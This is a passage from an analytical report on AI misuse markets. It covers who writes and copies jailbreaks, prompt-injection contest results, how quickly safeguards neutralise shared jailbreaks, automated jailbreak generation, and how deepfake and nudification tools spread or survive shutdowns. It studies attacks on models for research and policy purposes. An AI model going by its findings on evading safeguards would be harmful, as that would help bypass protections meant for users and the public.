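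However, none of these companies looks indispensable. Sellers put the WormGPT name on three different models in under two years, and the fake Claude reseller replaced the model without telling its customers. An attacker who loses access to one company's model can try another, and the attackers in OpenAI's reports already use other companies' models for other reasons. The three services that shut down in 2024 seem to be the exception, and their sellers may have thought a small business was not worth rebuilding.

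The evidence fits a market with many replaceable sellers and a few strong suppliers that can partly replace one another. If so, a ban by one company would mostly move attackers to a competitor, while similar restrictions by all the leading companies would hinder them more. How much more depends on how well an open-weight model could do the same work, which probably varies a great deal. A scammer who needs fluent messages loses little by switching to an open-weight model, but someone who wants an agent to run a long intrusion may lose a lot.

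In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) predicted in June 2025 that within a year attackers would run models locally and the companies could no longer see what they were doing. The 2026 reports show that plenty of attackers still used commercial models, including some with the skill to run their own, though Flashpoint's account suggests that others have already left. If many more follow, the companies would probably see less misuse, but they would have trouble telling from their own logs whether their safeguards had improved or the attackers had gone elsewhere.

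## Do a few people write the jailbreaks that everyone else uses?

Someone who wants a chatbot to answer a forbidden request can copy a jailbreak from a forum or website instead of writing one, and in 2023 many people did so word for word. A handful of jailbreaks accounted for thousands of uses in one large collection of conversations. Researchers know much less about who wrote the jailbreaks, and most of the useful counts date from 2023 and early 2024.

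Counting the websites that collect jailbreaks, or the people who copy them, doesn't show how many people invent them, because one website could hold the work of hundreds of inventors, or a hundred websites could all carry the same inventor's text.

### Who posted jailbreaks in 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of jailbreaks shared online. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts, the texts people give to a model, posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six servers (group chats) on the messaging platform Discord, three websites and two existing datasets. The researchers counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mainly going by the labels that posters and sites had used.

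The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632 (79%) shared only one. Only 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine jailbreaks each. The busiest shared 36 over 250 days and soon moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

Those 28 accounts shared about 19% of the 1,324 jailbreaks that came from sources listing accounts. They stand out for persistence, so the 28 accounts that shared the most jailbreaks may account for a larger share, though at most about 31% based on the published counts. The production of uncensored models is somewhat more concentrated, since 22 of more than a thousand producers made 31% of the original models.

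The person who posts a jailbreak may have copied it, so there could be far fewer inventors than accounts. Shen and colleagues also sorted the jailbreaks into 131 clusters of similar wording. About 91% of the clusters had fewer than nine jailbreaks, and on average two accounts shared each of these clusters over 42 days. The larger clusters averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. If each larger cluster grew out of one person's text, about a dozen people wrote the originals of the most widespread jailbreaks. Similar wording doesn't prove that, because several people may have contributed to a text before it became popular.

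The paper calls these clusters "communities," so they are easy to mistake for groups of people. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), for example, says the study found 131 jailbreak communities "over platforms such as Reddit and Discord."

Obscure jailbreaks could also work well. Shen and colleagues tested 129 jailbreaks from the smaller clusters on an early 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and 16 of them succeeded more than 95% of the time. Even if a dozen people had written all the famous jailbreaks, stopping those people would have left many effective jailbreaks in circulation.

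### From forums to collection sites

Until August 2023, between 62% and 100% of each month's new jailbreaks came from Reddit and Discord. From September, more than 75% came from websites. One website, FlowGPT, which also hosted malicious chatbots, accounted for 405 of the 1,405 jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues studied. They think people moved to websites because they could publish a jailbreak and a model together there as a ready-made service, while Reddit and Discord became places to advertise.

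Part of the shift may reflect what people were sharing. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) relabeled 2,674 entries that the Shen dataset listed as jailbreaks and kept only about 900 as general-purpose jailbreaks, which a user can combine with any harmful request. It rejected 1,036 entries, all from FlowGPT, as single-purpose scenarios, mostly long stories meant to produce sexual content. Its version of the dataset had more entries than the original paper reports, so the two counts don't match exactly. Even so, FlowGPT probably hosted a much smaller share of the general-purpose jailbreaks than of all the texts labeled as jailbreaks.

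The study could also miss jailbreaks that people kept to themselves. Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later. But members of one Discord group, to avoid detection, asked others not to repost their jailbreaks publicly, and those jailbreaks took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

Discord remained important after 2023. *PrompTrend* (2025), a project that tracks jailbreaks online, first found 42.9% of its jailbreaks on Discord. That figure depends on which platforms the project monitored, but it suggests that websites didn't replace chat servers.

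In December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had more than 229,000 members, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025). In 2023 the forum had about 13,500 members, and Shen and colleagues found that only 183 accounts, a little over 1%, had posted jailbreaks there. Most members presumably came to read, copy or discuss them. The forum supplied 225 of the study's jailbreaks, or 16%, and the rest came from elsewhere.

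PiunikaWeb reported that members were moving to Discord servers and that some were putting their jailbreaks on decentralized platforms, but it gave no numbers, so it is unclear how many simply stopped. Around the same time, X announced terms of service, effective January 15, 2026, that forbid users to jailbreak its AI.

### How often people copy them

Conversation logs are better evidence of copying than forum posts. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of about 1.04 million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, collected between April 2023 and May 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. Many of the jailbreaks in the dataset were exact copies of texts circulating online.

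The seven most prominent jailbreaks appeared 9,845 times. If each appearance was in a separate conversation, they featured in just under 1% of conversations. The top jailbreak accounted for 40% of these appearances and the top three for 80%. Both shares would be lower if the total included less common jailbreaks, which Zhao and colleagues did not count.

The ranking changes if we count addresses instead of uses. The most used jailbreak was used 3,903 times, but from only 211 addresses, an average of more than 18 uses each. The jailbreak that gave Shen and colleagues' paper its title was used 2,337 times from 531 addresses. All uses of the seven jailbreaks came from at most 1,297 addresses, or 0.6% of the total, so a small minority did nearly all the copying that the researchers measured.

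These figures probably overstate how common copied jailbreaks were among ChatGPT users. The service was free and required no account, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that this may have attracted people who wanted to push the model's limits. Addresses also don't correspond exactly to people, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which analyzes a larger release of the same data, treats results about individual users with caution.

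Piet and colleagues found far fewer jailbreaks in the same source, identifying 54 general-purpose ones among about 19,700 WildChat prompts (0.3%). They reviewed by hand only the prompts that drew a toxic reply from another model, so they would have missed jailbreaks that failed on that model. Their definition of a jailbreak was also narrower, excluding texts written only to obtain sexual stories.

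Most of these users wanted sexual content, which accounted for 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as toxic. Much of it may have been fiction about invented characters, which often harms nobody and breaks no law, so the number of copied jailbreaks is not a measure of misuse.

The most widely copied jailbreak was also the least effective of the seven. Toxicity filters flagged a reply in only 16% of its uses, compared with more than 60% for each of five others. The filters could miss harmful answers written in polite language, but people probably also kept copying a famous jailbreak after it had stopped working well.

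### What contests show about inventors

Public contests show more clearly who invents attacks, because the organizers can link each attempt to an entrant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

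The contest tested indirect prompt injection, which differs slightly from jailbreaking. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page, and an AI agent that reads it may then act against its own user, whereas in a jailbreak the user tries to get around the safeguards. Both involve writing text that overcomes a model's training, so the contest is a reasonable but imperfect guide to who is good at writing jailbreaks.

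The 50 busiest entrants, 11% of the total, accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, while the other entrants averaged about 80 attempts and two or three successes. Dziemian and colleagues say that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. But the busiest entrants succeeded on around 3% of their attempts, about the same rate as everyone else. Their lead seems to have come mostly from making more attempts, though some may have chosen harder targets.

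The contest also produced five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. Four of the families each had a single author, and nine people contributed to the fifth. The largest family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, which shows that one person can write a text that many others could reuse. It is less surprising that four families had single authors, because the researchers grouped attacks by similar wording and people competing for prizes have little reason to share their best work.

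Some attacks transfer between models much better than others. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model in the contest. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten weaker models seldom worked on the strongest ones. If jailbreaks behave the same way, a few that are hard to find could work for users of many chatbots.

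Contest results are probably weaker evidence about ordinary users, because entrants had a reason to keep attacking after their first success, while someone who only wants an answer can stop once a copied jailbreak works.

### How long a jailbreak lasts

A jailbreak is as easy to copy as the public code behind face-swapping or Heretic, but the model it targets usually runs on a company's computers. If the company retrains the model or adds a filter, every copy of the jailbreak may stop working at once, including copies inside chatbots that resell jailbroken access. A company can't disable copies of an uncensored model this way.

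Shen and colleagues measured this by asking three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 the same 390 questions, with and without jailbreaks. The table shows how often the model answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question alone | With jailbreaks from the 11 main clusters | With 129 less common jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 64% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 61% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 16% |

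By November, people who copied one of these jailbreaks would usually have done better by just asking their question. The questions included requests for legal and financial advice, which the model often gave without a jailbreak. The November version refused even harmless questions, such as a simple sum, when they came with jailbreaks that had previously worked. OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that recognized the jailbreak texts.

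Even with the safeguard, rewording the main jailbreaks raised the average success rate from 10% to between 27% and 39%, and three of the less common jailbreaks worked more than 80% of the time. The table also shows that a new version isn't always safer, since the June version was almost as vulnerable as the March one.

Concentration makes jailbreaks easier for a company to stop, because when thousands of people paste the same text, the company has many chances to notice it and can stop all of them with one change. A jailbreak that only a few people know is harder to find, and the Discord users who asked others not to share their jailbreaks seem to have understood this.

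A company that blocks a popular jailbreak protects only its own model. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the best jailbreaks, mostly written for ChatGPT, also succeeded more than 90% of the time on four models from other developers, so each developer has to block them separately.

A jailbreak's typical lifetime in days is harder to estimate. One of the five most effective jailbreaks in the 2023 study had been online for more than 240 days, but it may not have worked for all that time. Piet and colleagues looked instead at how quickly new jailbreaks stop resembling old ones. They trained a detector on one month of data from early 2023 and tested it on later months. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, so most later jailbreaks still resembled the earlier ones.

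That result may understate how quickly jailbreaks changed. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the data were repeated draws from only 76 texts on JailbreakChat, a site where users voted for the jailbreaks that worked. Piet and colleagues used the votes to simulate which jailbreaks people would copy each day. They also assumed that nobody was changing their jailbreaks to avoid the detector, though a determined attacker would.

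Later evidence suggests that shared jailbreaks have become less effective. *PrompTrend* found that jailbreaks from Discord succeeded 3.9% of the time against Claude models and 1.6% against OpenAI's. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the collected attacks, the success rate was 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that drop comes from how the attacks were selected, because about one in eight had qualified for the collection by succeeding against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

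Old attacks can still work on new models, however. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded. The attacks also worked on models outside the contest.

### Models that write jailbreaks

Inventing a jailbreak no longer requires a person. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* summarizes a method in which one model writes jailbreaks for another and refines them without human input. Another automated method succeeded more than 90% of the time against models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2, even when it started from weak examples. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can also jailbreak autonomously, according to the title of the 2025 paper *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*. Dziemian and colleagues note that AI developers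 have tested new models with an automated attacker built by Gray Swan.

So far, people seem to have relied mainly on human-written jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues left automated ones out of their data because they were less common, were expensive to use and required expertise. Shen and colleagues observed that automated methods often start from jailbreaks that people have shared, so the people who write those jailbreaks could remain important. Both points are probably weaker now that models are cheaper and more capable.

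If automated methods become easy to use, a person could generate a new jailbreak for each request without needing a forum or a collection site. The people who invent jailbreaks would then matter less than the programs and models that write them, and those could be more concentrated than the human authors were. Companies would also lose the advantage of seeing the same text thousands of times.

Piet and colleagues designed a second detector partly to catch jailbreaks that look nothing like earlier ones. When a prompt draws a harmful reply, the system replaces the request in it with ten other harmful requests and checks whether the model answers those too. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while a detector that they kept retraining on new data missed 0.2%, but it was better at catching kinds of machine-written jailbreaks that weren't in the training data.

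## Why do some tools win, and does that predict which capabilities spread?

Thousands of people make face models, uncensored models and jailbreaks, but most users end up with the same few, or with tools built on the same few models. Several ordinary causes explain much of this, and we can use them to predict roughly what kind of misuse will spread and which stage will be concentrated, but not which tool will win or when.

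### Most people want something ready-made

Few would-be misusers can adapt a model themselves, so most use what somebody else has prepared. Criminals worked this way long before AI. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) explain that sellers on underground forums first offered attack tools that were hard to use, and other people earned money by helping buyers set them up. As the tools improved, renting out the tool and the help together became more profitable. Most cybercrime now relies on scripts, templates and other resources that somebody else made.

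Prices for synthetic intimate imagery suggest that packaging has improved. In a 2023 advertisement quoted by Hughes and colleagues, a forum seller charged $1 to turn a woman's photo into a nude image, or about $0.83 each for 90. The nudification sites that ISD surveyed in 2026 typically charged $0.10 to $0.50. Hughes and colleagues suggest that such prices could show how well safeguards work, because people pay for these images only when they can't easily make them. One advertisement is thin evidence, but lower prices are what one would expect if the images had become easier to make.

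### Tools are expensive to build and cheap to copy

A tool only has to be built once. If that takes 100 hours, the work comes to ten hours per user when ten people use it and 36 seconds per user when 10,000 do. Few people gain by starting from scratch, so newer tools tend to reuse older code, as the eight face-swap repositories did.

A service is harder to copy than its code, because its operator also needs customers, a way to take payments, and accounts that survive platform bans. Hughes and colleagues found that people who automated large numbers of social media accounts needed considerable skill to avoid detection, even with AI tools. An established operator can therefore keep an advantage after its software becomes free.

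### Newcomers take what they see first

Someone who doesn't know the field will probably use the first tool that works. The number of applications using uncensored models began to climb as Ollama's library matured, before Heretic multiplied the supply of models. Search engines also supplied a quarter of the visits to the ten largest nudification sites in ISD's data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, when hosting sites remove a model, copies become harder to find, which is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though determined ones can still get it.

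Chatbots may become another source of recommendations. Hughes and colleagues found forum members trying to get the major chatbots to mention their brands, mainly by planting posts on sites that the chatbots draw on, such as Reddit. One said that chatbots took at least 30% of their sources from him when answering questions in his field, but that this had not yet brought him any visitors. If these efforts work, a seller who is good at planting posts could become the default without having the best tool.

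### Buyers have nobody to complain to

People who buy an illegal service and get nothing can't easily go to the police, so they rely on names that other people recognize. Lin and colleagues paid for three malicious chatbots they never received, and Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in 2026 in fake offers to resell access to Claude. This reliance on known names may be why different sellers put the WormGPT name on unrelated models.

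Buyers also rely on experienced forum members. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum similar to Reddit. They divided fraud into six stages, from hacking tools to money laundering. Accounts active in at least three stages made up 8.8% of the 50,761 accounts but wrote 48.4% of the posts and comments. Half of these accounts stayed active for at least 206 days, while the typical account outside the group lasted less than a day. The definition creates part of this gap, because frequent posters are more likely to appear in several stages. Still, newcomers to these communities probably get much of their advice from a small group of regulars.

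### A simple rich-get-richer model

Popularity can produce concentration even among equally good tools. Suppose there are four identical tools, A, B, C and D, with one user each. Each newcomer usually picks a tool with probability proportional to its present number of users, but 4% of the time picks one of the four at random. If tool $i$ has $x_i$ of the $N$ users so far, the chance that the next person picks it is

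$$P_i = 0.96\,\frac{x_i}{N} + 0.04 \times \frac{1}{4}$$

Suppose the first two newcomers happen to pick A and the third picks B. The chances change as follows.

| Users of A, B, C and D | Next picks A | Next picks B | Next picks C | Next picks D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 39% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 49% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 3, 2, 1, 1 | 42% | 28% | 15% | 15% |

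After two newcomers pick tool A, it is almost three times as likely as any other tool to gain the next user, although it is no better. If they had picked D instead, D would have had the same advantage.

The long-run shares are easiest to calculate without the random picks. Averaged over many runs of the process, the largest of the four tools then ends up with 52% of users, the second with 27%, the third with 15% and the smallest with 6%. Each tool is equally likely to finish in any position.

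The random picks pull the shares back toward equality, but very slowly. If one tool has half of the first 100 users, it will still have about 42% on average when there are a million. An early lead is therefore useful for forecasting, but the model can't predict the winner before any tool has a lead.

The model doesn't include differences in quality or the arrival of new tools. Under its rules, a newcomer with no users would almost never overtake an established leader. Within four months of its release, however, Flux had more deepfake variants than Stable Diffusion in Hawkins and colleagues' sample. Grok also began with an advantage the model doesn't include, because X had already put it in front of millions of people.

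### A model fitted to Hugging Face

Bhandari and colleagues used a more realistic model to describe how base models on Hugging Face gain fine-tunes. They adapted it from a 2013 model of how scientific papers collect citations. In that model, papers gain citations faster if they already have many, if they are more attractive than others, and if they are at the right age. Interest rises after publication and then fades. Applied to Hugging Face, this gives the number of fine-tunes $t$ months after a base model's release:

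$$c(t) = m\left(e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)} - 1\right)$$

Here $m$ is a constant, which Bhandari and colleagues set to 1, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which climbs from 0 to 1. Each base model has three parameters of its own:

- Immediacy ($\mu$) determines how soon interest peaks. A smaller value means an earlier peak.
- Longevity ($\sigma$) determines how slowly interest fades.
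- Relative fitness ($\lambda$) is the model's attractiveness compared with others. It alone determines the eventual total, which is $e^{\lambda} - 1$.

If two models both have an immediacy of 2, one with a fitness of 5 has 11 fine-tunes after about seven months, and one with a fitness of 6 has 19. Eventually they reach 147 and 402. A small early difference can therefore mean a large later one, and a small error in estimating fitness can make a forecast badly wrong.

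In the citation model, unlike in the four-tool example, early luck doesn't change the final total. Two models with the same three parameters end up with the same total, so winners win because they are fitter. But a forecaster can only estimate fitness from growth that has already happened.

Bhandari and colleagues report that the curve fits most models reasonably well. Their estimates for the 50 models with the most fine-tunes are less encouraging:

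- The fitting failed for ten models, all released between July and September 2024, only a few months before the study. These are the models for which a forecast would have been most useful.
- Another ten had estimated fitness values above 30,000, which imply impossibly large totals.
- Of the other 30, 18 had values of 15 or more. Taken literally, each of those would eventually have over three million fine-tunes, more than the number of public models of all kinds on Hugging Face in February 2026.

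A curve that fits past growth closely can still predict future growth poorly. Bhandari and colleagues also applied the formula to downloads, using 20 days of data to predict that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion within 75 days. That forecast was probably far too high, since it is about 34 times the total for the popular Qwen model that Sokhansanj used as a comparison. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that the formula fits downloads less well, partly because they had no figures from before September 2024.

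### When did abuse take off?

If packaging matters more than invention, a harmful capability should spread when somebody makes it easy to use, not when researchers first demonstrate it. Four cases allow a rough test of this prediction.

| Capability | Research result | First widely used easy tool | Signs of rising abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swap video | November 2016 | FakeApp, January 2018 | Reddit's deepfake forum grew from about 15,000 members in late January 2018 to about 90,000 by February 7 |
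| Undressing a photo | November 2016 | DeepNude, June 2019 | More than 100,000 women had altered images shared publicly on Telegram by July 2020 |
| Voice cloning | 2018 | ElevenLabs' public test version, January 2023 | Misuse reported within days, but no reliable long-term count |
| Turning a photo into a sexual video | September 2022 | No clear date, probably 2025 | 13 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse found in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025 |

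A team led from Ghent University published a neural face-swapping method in November 2016. A year later, the Reddit user u/deepfakes began posting face-swapped sexual videos, and FakeApp then let people make them without writing code. Membership of the Reddit forum for these videos multiplied within weeks of the app's release, but news coverage was growing at the same time, and some new members may have only watched the videos.

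DeepNude used pix2pix, a general method for turning one kind of picture into another, which Berkeley researchers had published in November 2016. For two and a half years, anyone with enough skill could have used the method to build a similar program. DeepNude's creators gave it a simple interface, then withdrew the program within days of its launch. Copies survived, and a Telegram bot reportedly built on the same software made the images for people who didn't want to install anything. The count of more than 100,000 women comes from Sensity, formerly Deeptrace, and covers only publicly shared images, so the real number was probably higher.

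Researchers at Baidu and Google showed in 2018 that a system could clone a voice from a short recording. In 2019 an insurer said that criminals had probably used an AI voice to trick a British energy company into sending them €220,000, so some criminals seem to have used voice cloning years before it was easy. ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning website to the public in January 2023, and within days 4chan users were making celebrities appear to say hateful things. Pranks and harassment clearly increased after this easy tool appeared. It is harder to tell whether fraud did too, because fraud figures rarely separate cloned voices from other methods.

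Meta showed an image-to-video system, which animates a still picture, in September 2022. In February 2025, Alibaba released Wan, the model family used to make most of the sexual deepfake videos in Cui and colleagues' 4chan sample. The first easy-to-use tool has no clear date because nudification sites added video to services they already ran. The Internet Watch Foundation's count of a related kind of abuse rose from 13 to 3,440 in a year. That count also depends on how hard its analysts looked, but better searching is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

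In each case, the clearest evidence of widespread abuse comes after the easy tool or, for video, after open models that people could package. This supports the prediction, but less strongly than it seems to. People remember these capabilities because their abuse became widespread, so the test leaves out easy tools that nobody adopted. Tools also usually became more convincing as they became easier to use, and a convincing tool would probably have attracted more people even if it had stayed awkward to use. The delay from research to easy tool ranged from 14 months to more than four years, so the research date is a poor guide to when abuse will begin.

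### Easy tools that few criminals adopted

Cybercrime forums provide the best counterexamples. Hughes and colleagues searched a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads that mentioned AI-related words from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to December 2025, and read about 3,200 closely. Some threads had little to do with AI, since the search words included "model" and "prompt."

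Ordinary chatbots were easy to use, and malicious chatbots were advertised as answering anything, but beginners reported little success with either. The researchers found no significant evidence that malicious chatbots had helped beginners learn or build working tools. People who could already program found ordinary chatbots useful for saving time, mostly on generic tasks. Beginners did better with ready-made scripts, which were already easy to get.

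Interest in malicious chatbots had fallen since early 2024, and WormGPT never appeared in more than 25 threads a month. Discussion of voice cloning stayed low and steady, with no obvious jump after the easy-to-use tools arrived.

These results suggest a narrower prediction, that an easy tool spreads when it removes the obstacle that was stopping people and they have no easier alternative. Before nudification services, a person who wanted a fake nude picture needed photo-editing skills or had to find someone who had them. A beginner who wanted to attack a website could already rent an attack service, so they didn't need a chatbot that wrote mediocre code. Criminals who did adopt AI mostly used it to produce text and pictures in bulk for spam websites, fake social media accounts and romance scams. Even for these uses, some complained that returns were falling as everyone produced more.

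The forum evidence may already be out of date. Hughes and colleagues extended their search to July 2026 and found that many forum users had taken up Claude for programming since January, though beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results without expertise. But they studied only forums that anyone could join, and they acknowledge that more professional groups may behave differently. The 560 banned accounts that had used Claude to develop malware also show that some people were using AI, whether or not they discussed it on forums.

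Adoption was also slow on Dread. Sundriyal and colleagues searched its nine fraud communities for 32 AI-related terms, covering February 2018 to January 2026. Only 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30% of the total, contained one. The hacking community accounted for 62% of them. The money-laundering community first mentioned AI in February 2025, 27 months after ChatGPT's release, and had only five mentions in all.

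The 0.30% figure includes almost five years before ChatGPT's release. Mentions rose from 1.4 per month before the release to about 29 per month afterward, but that is still a small part of the discussion. Counting words also misses anyone who uses a chatbot to write a scam message and doesn't say so.

Forum discussion is an incomplete guide to which AI tools criminals use. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures of more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses above $893 million. Much of this fraud may come from groups that don't discuss their methods on open forums.

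### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone who packages a model to run on other people's computers needs an open-weight model, so the gap between closed and open models limits what they can offer. Researchers usually measure the gap as the time since the best closed model reached an open model's current score. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average at four months for January to May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

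The gap seems to be longer for cyberattacks. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated networks that a model had to break into step by step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and a closed model from nearly seven months earlier on the simulated networks. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a similar gap for the newer GLM-5.3.

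AISI notes that its results can't show when open models will catch up with two closed models released in April 2026, which brought some of the largest improvements it had seen. A preliminary test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July, was still significantly behind the most recent closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

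A model in a local tool also has to run on hardware that users own. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an August 2025 estimate that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. Someone packaging a local tool in December 2026 can therefore probably offer what the best closed models could do in late 2025 or early 2026. People who can afford to rent computing power can use larger open models sooner, often cheaply. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro performed worse on the simulated networks.

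The lag doesn't limit sellers whose chatbots pass requests to a closed model, and it matters little for abuse that doesn't need the best model. Open image models have been good enough for nudification for years.

### What the pattern can forecast

The evidence supports forecasts about the kind of misuse that will spread. Misuse is most likely to spread when many people want to do it, an available model can do it well, and no easy method exists yet. Writing attack software from published security fixes may meet these conditions. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had written working attacks on six Firefox releases, using fixes that had not yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 each. That is still expensive and takes skill. If somebody turns the method into a cheap tool, many more people could use it, although the forum evidence suggests that beginners may prefer older ready-made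 attacks if those still work.

The stage where misuse will concentrate is also fairly predictable. Many people will probably keep making add-ons, prompts and altered models, but most of what they make will probably depend on a few base models and pass through a few hosting sites or default libraries. A new tool that automates a difficult step can quickly concentrate production, as Heretic did.

We can't use this pattern to predict which tool will win, as Grok's sudden rise showed. It is safer to predict that a leading tool will stay ahead for a while. DeepFaceLab led for at least three years, but a lead can also end within months, as Flux showed.

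Dates are nearly as hard to predict. The lag gives a rough earliest date for a tool that runs entirely on users' own computers, but somebody still has to decide to build it. A company that controls a closed model can also make a harmful capability easy to use overnight by adding a feature.

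## What happens when a leading tool or site is shut down?

Shutting down a leading tool reduces misuse only by the amount that doesn't reappear elsewhere. The best-measured cases are police seizures of attack-for-hire sites, after which attacks fell by 20–40% but recovered within about six weeks. The best-known deepfake site closed in May 2025, and its operators said it would not return. Activity on three other sites rose around the same time, but the rise on the most similar one had begun weeks earlier.

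### A simple sum

Suppose a tool accounts for a share $s$ of some kind of misuse. After it closes, a fraction $m$ of its activity moves to other tools, or to the same service at a new address. If newcomers add activity equal to $n$ of the original total, the net fall in misuse is

$$F = s(1-m) - n$$

If a tool accounts for 50% of misuse and 70% of its activity moves to other tools when it is shut down, total misuse falls by 15% (0.5 × 0.3). Publicity about the closure can reduce that fall by introducing new people to this kind of tool. If their misuse equals 10% of the original total, the net fall is 5%, and if it equals 15%, there is no fall.

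A tool's share of users limits how much shutting it down can reduce the total audience. The largest nudification site that ISD found had about 22% of visitors, so closing it could reduce the audience by about 22% at most, and by less than 7% if 70% of its users moved to other sites.

The fraction of users who move to another tool also changes over time, since someone who gives up for a week may find a replacement within a month. A two-week study will therefore tend to find a larger effect from a shutdown than a year-long one. Researchers can seldom measure this movement directly, and nobody did when the large redistributor of uncensored models disappeared from Hugging Face.

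### From Reddit's ban to MrDeepFakes

Reddit banned its deepfake forum in February 2018. Eight days later, a new site called MrDeepFakes opened to host sexual deepfakes and discussion of how to make them (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023, *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*). From January 2020 to August 2021, its forum averaged about 725 posts a month, or 9.5% of the Reddit forum's peak in January 2018.

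The ban may not have had as large or lasting an effect as this suggests, because the peak came in the middle of a craze that might have faded anyway, and the new forum's activity doesn't include people who moved to chat groups on Discord and Telegram. The number of deepfake videos also kept growing, according to Deeptrace's 2019 count, so a ban can reduce discussion of a tool without reducing its use.

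The ban may also have made the community more dependent on one site. Timmerman and colleagues found that many members distrusted mainstream platforms and saw MrDeepFakes as their only real option for learning the technique. DeepFaceLab's project page linked to the site eight times, and more than half of 30 sampled YouTube tutorials linked to the project page of DeepFaceLab or a related program, DeepFaceLive. Beginners could therefore get from an ordinary tutorial to MrDeepFakes in two clicks.

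MrDeepFakes grew quickly from 2021. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) counted about 43,000 videos on the site in November 2023. They depicted some 3,800 people and had been viewed more than 1.5 billion times. The site had about 611,000 public forum profiles, but only 1,880 users had uploaded videos, and 657 of those users had uploaded more than 95% of the videos.

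MrDeepFakes also had a marketplace where people could request custom videos. Han and colleagues found 830 paid requests and 411 unpaid ones. Few requests gave a price, but in 58 posts that did, sellers asked for $87.50 on average, with prices ranging from $1 to $1,500. Among paid requests that got a reply, half got one within 16 hours. About 230 users replied to requests, and one of them replied to 531.

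Some features of this market would have helped it survive without the site. About a quarter of video descriptions gave contact details or invited private messages, often through Telegram, Discord or email. 35% of videos linked to outside pages, about half of them payment or subscription sites. More than 90% of the 707 buyers had made just one public request, possibly because they then dealt privately with a seller.

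Other features were harder to move. The site gave 488 users a "verified" badge after checking that they made their own videos, which helped buyers avoid bad sellers. It also hosted detailed guides where members helped one another with software problems. When the site closed, beginners lost this help, while buyers who already knew a good seller lost little.

### Why the site closed

MrDeepFakes shut down on May 5, 2025. According to NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), a notice on the homepage said that "a critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that the resulting data loss made it impossible to continue. The notice said the site would not relaunch and that anyone claiming otherwise was fake.

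A week before the closure, the U.S. House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish synthetic intimate imagery and places duties on platforms. The timing suggests that the provider was worried about the law, but nobody has confirmed a connection. The timing also makes it almost impossible to separate the effects of the law from those of the closure.

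### What happened on three other sites

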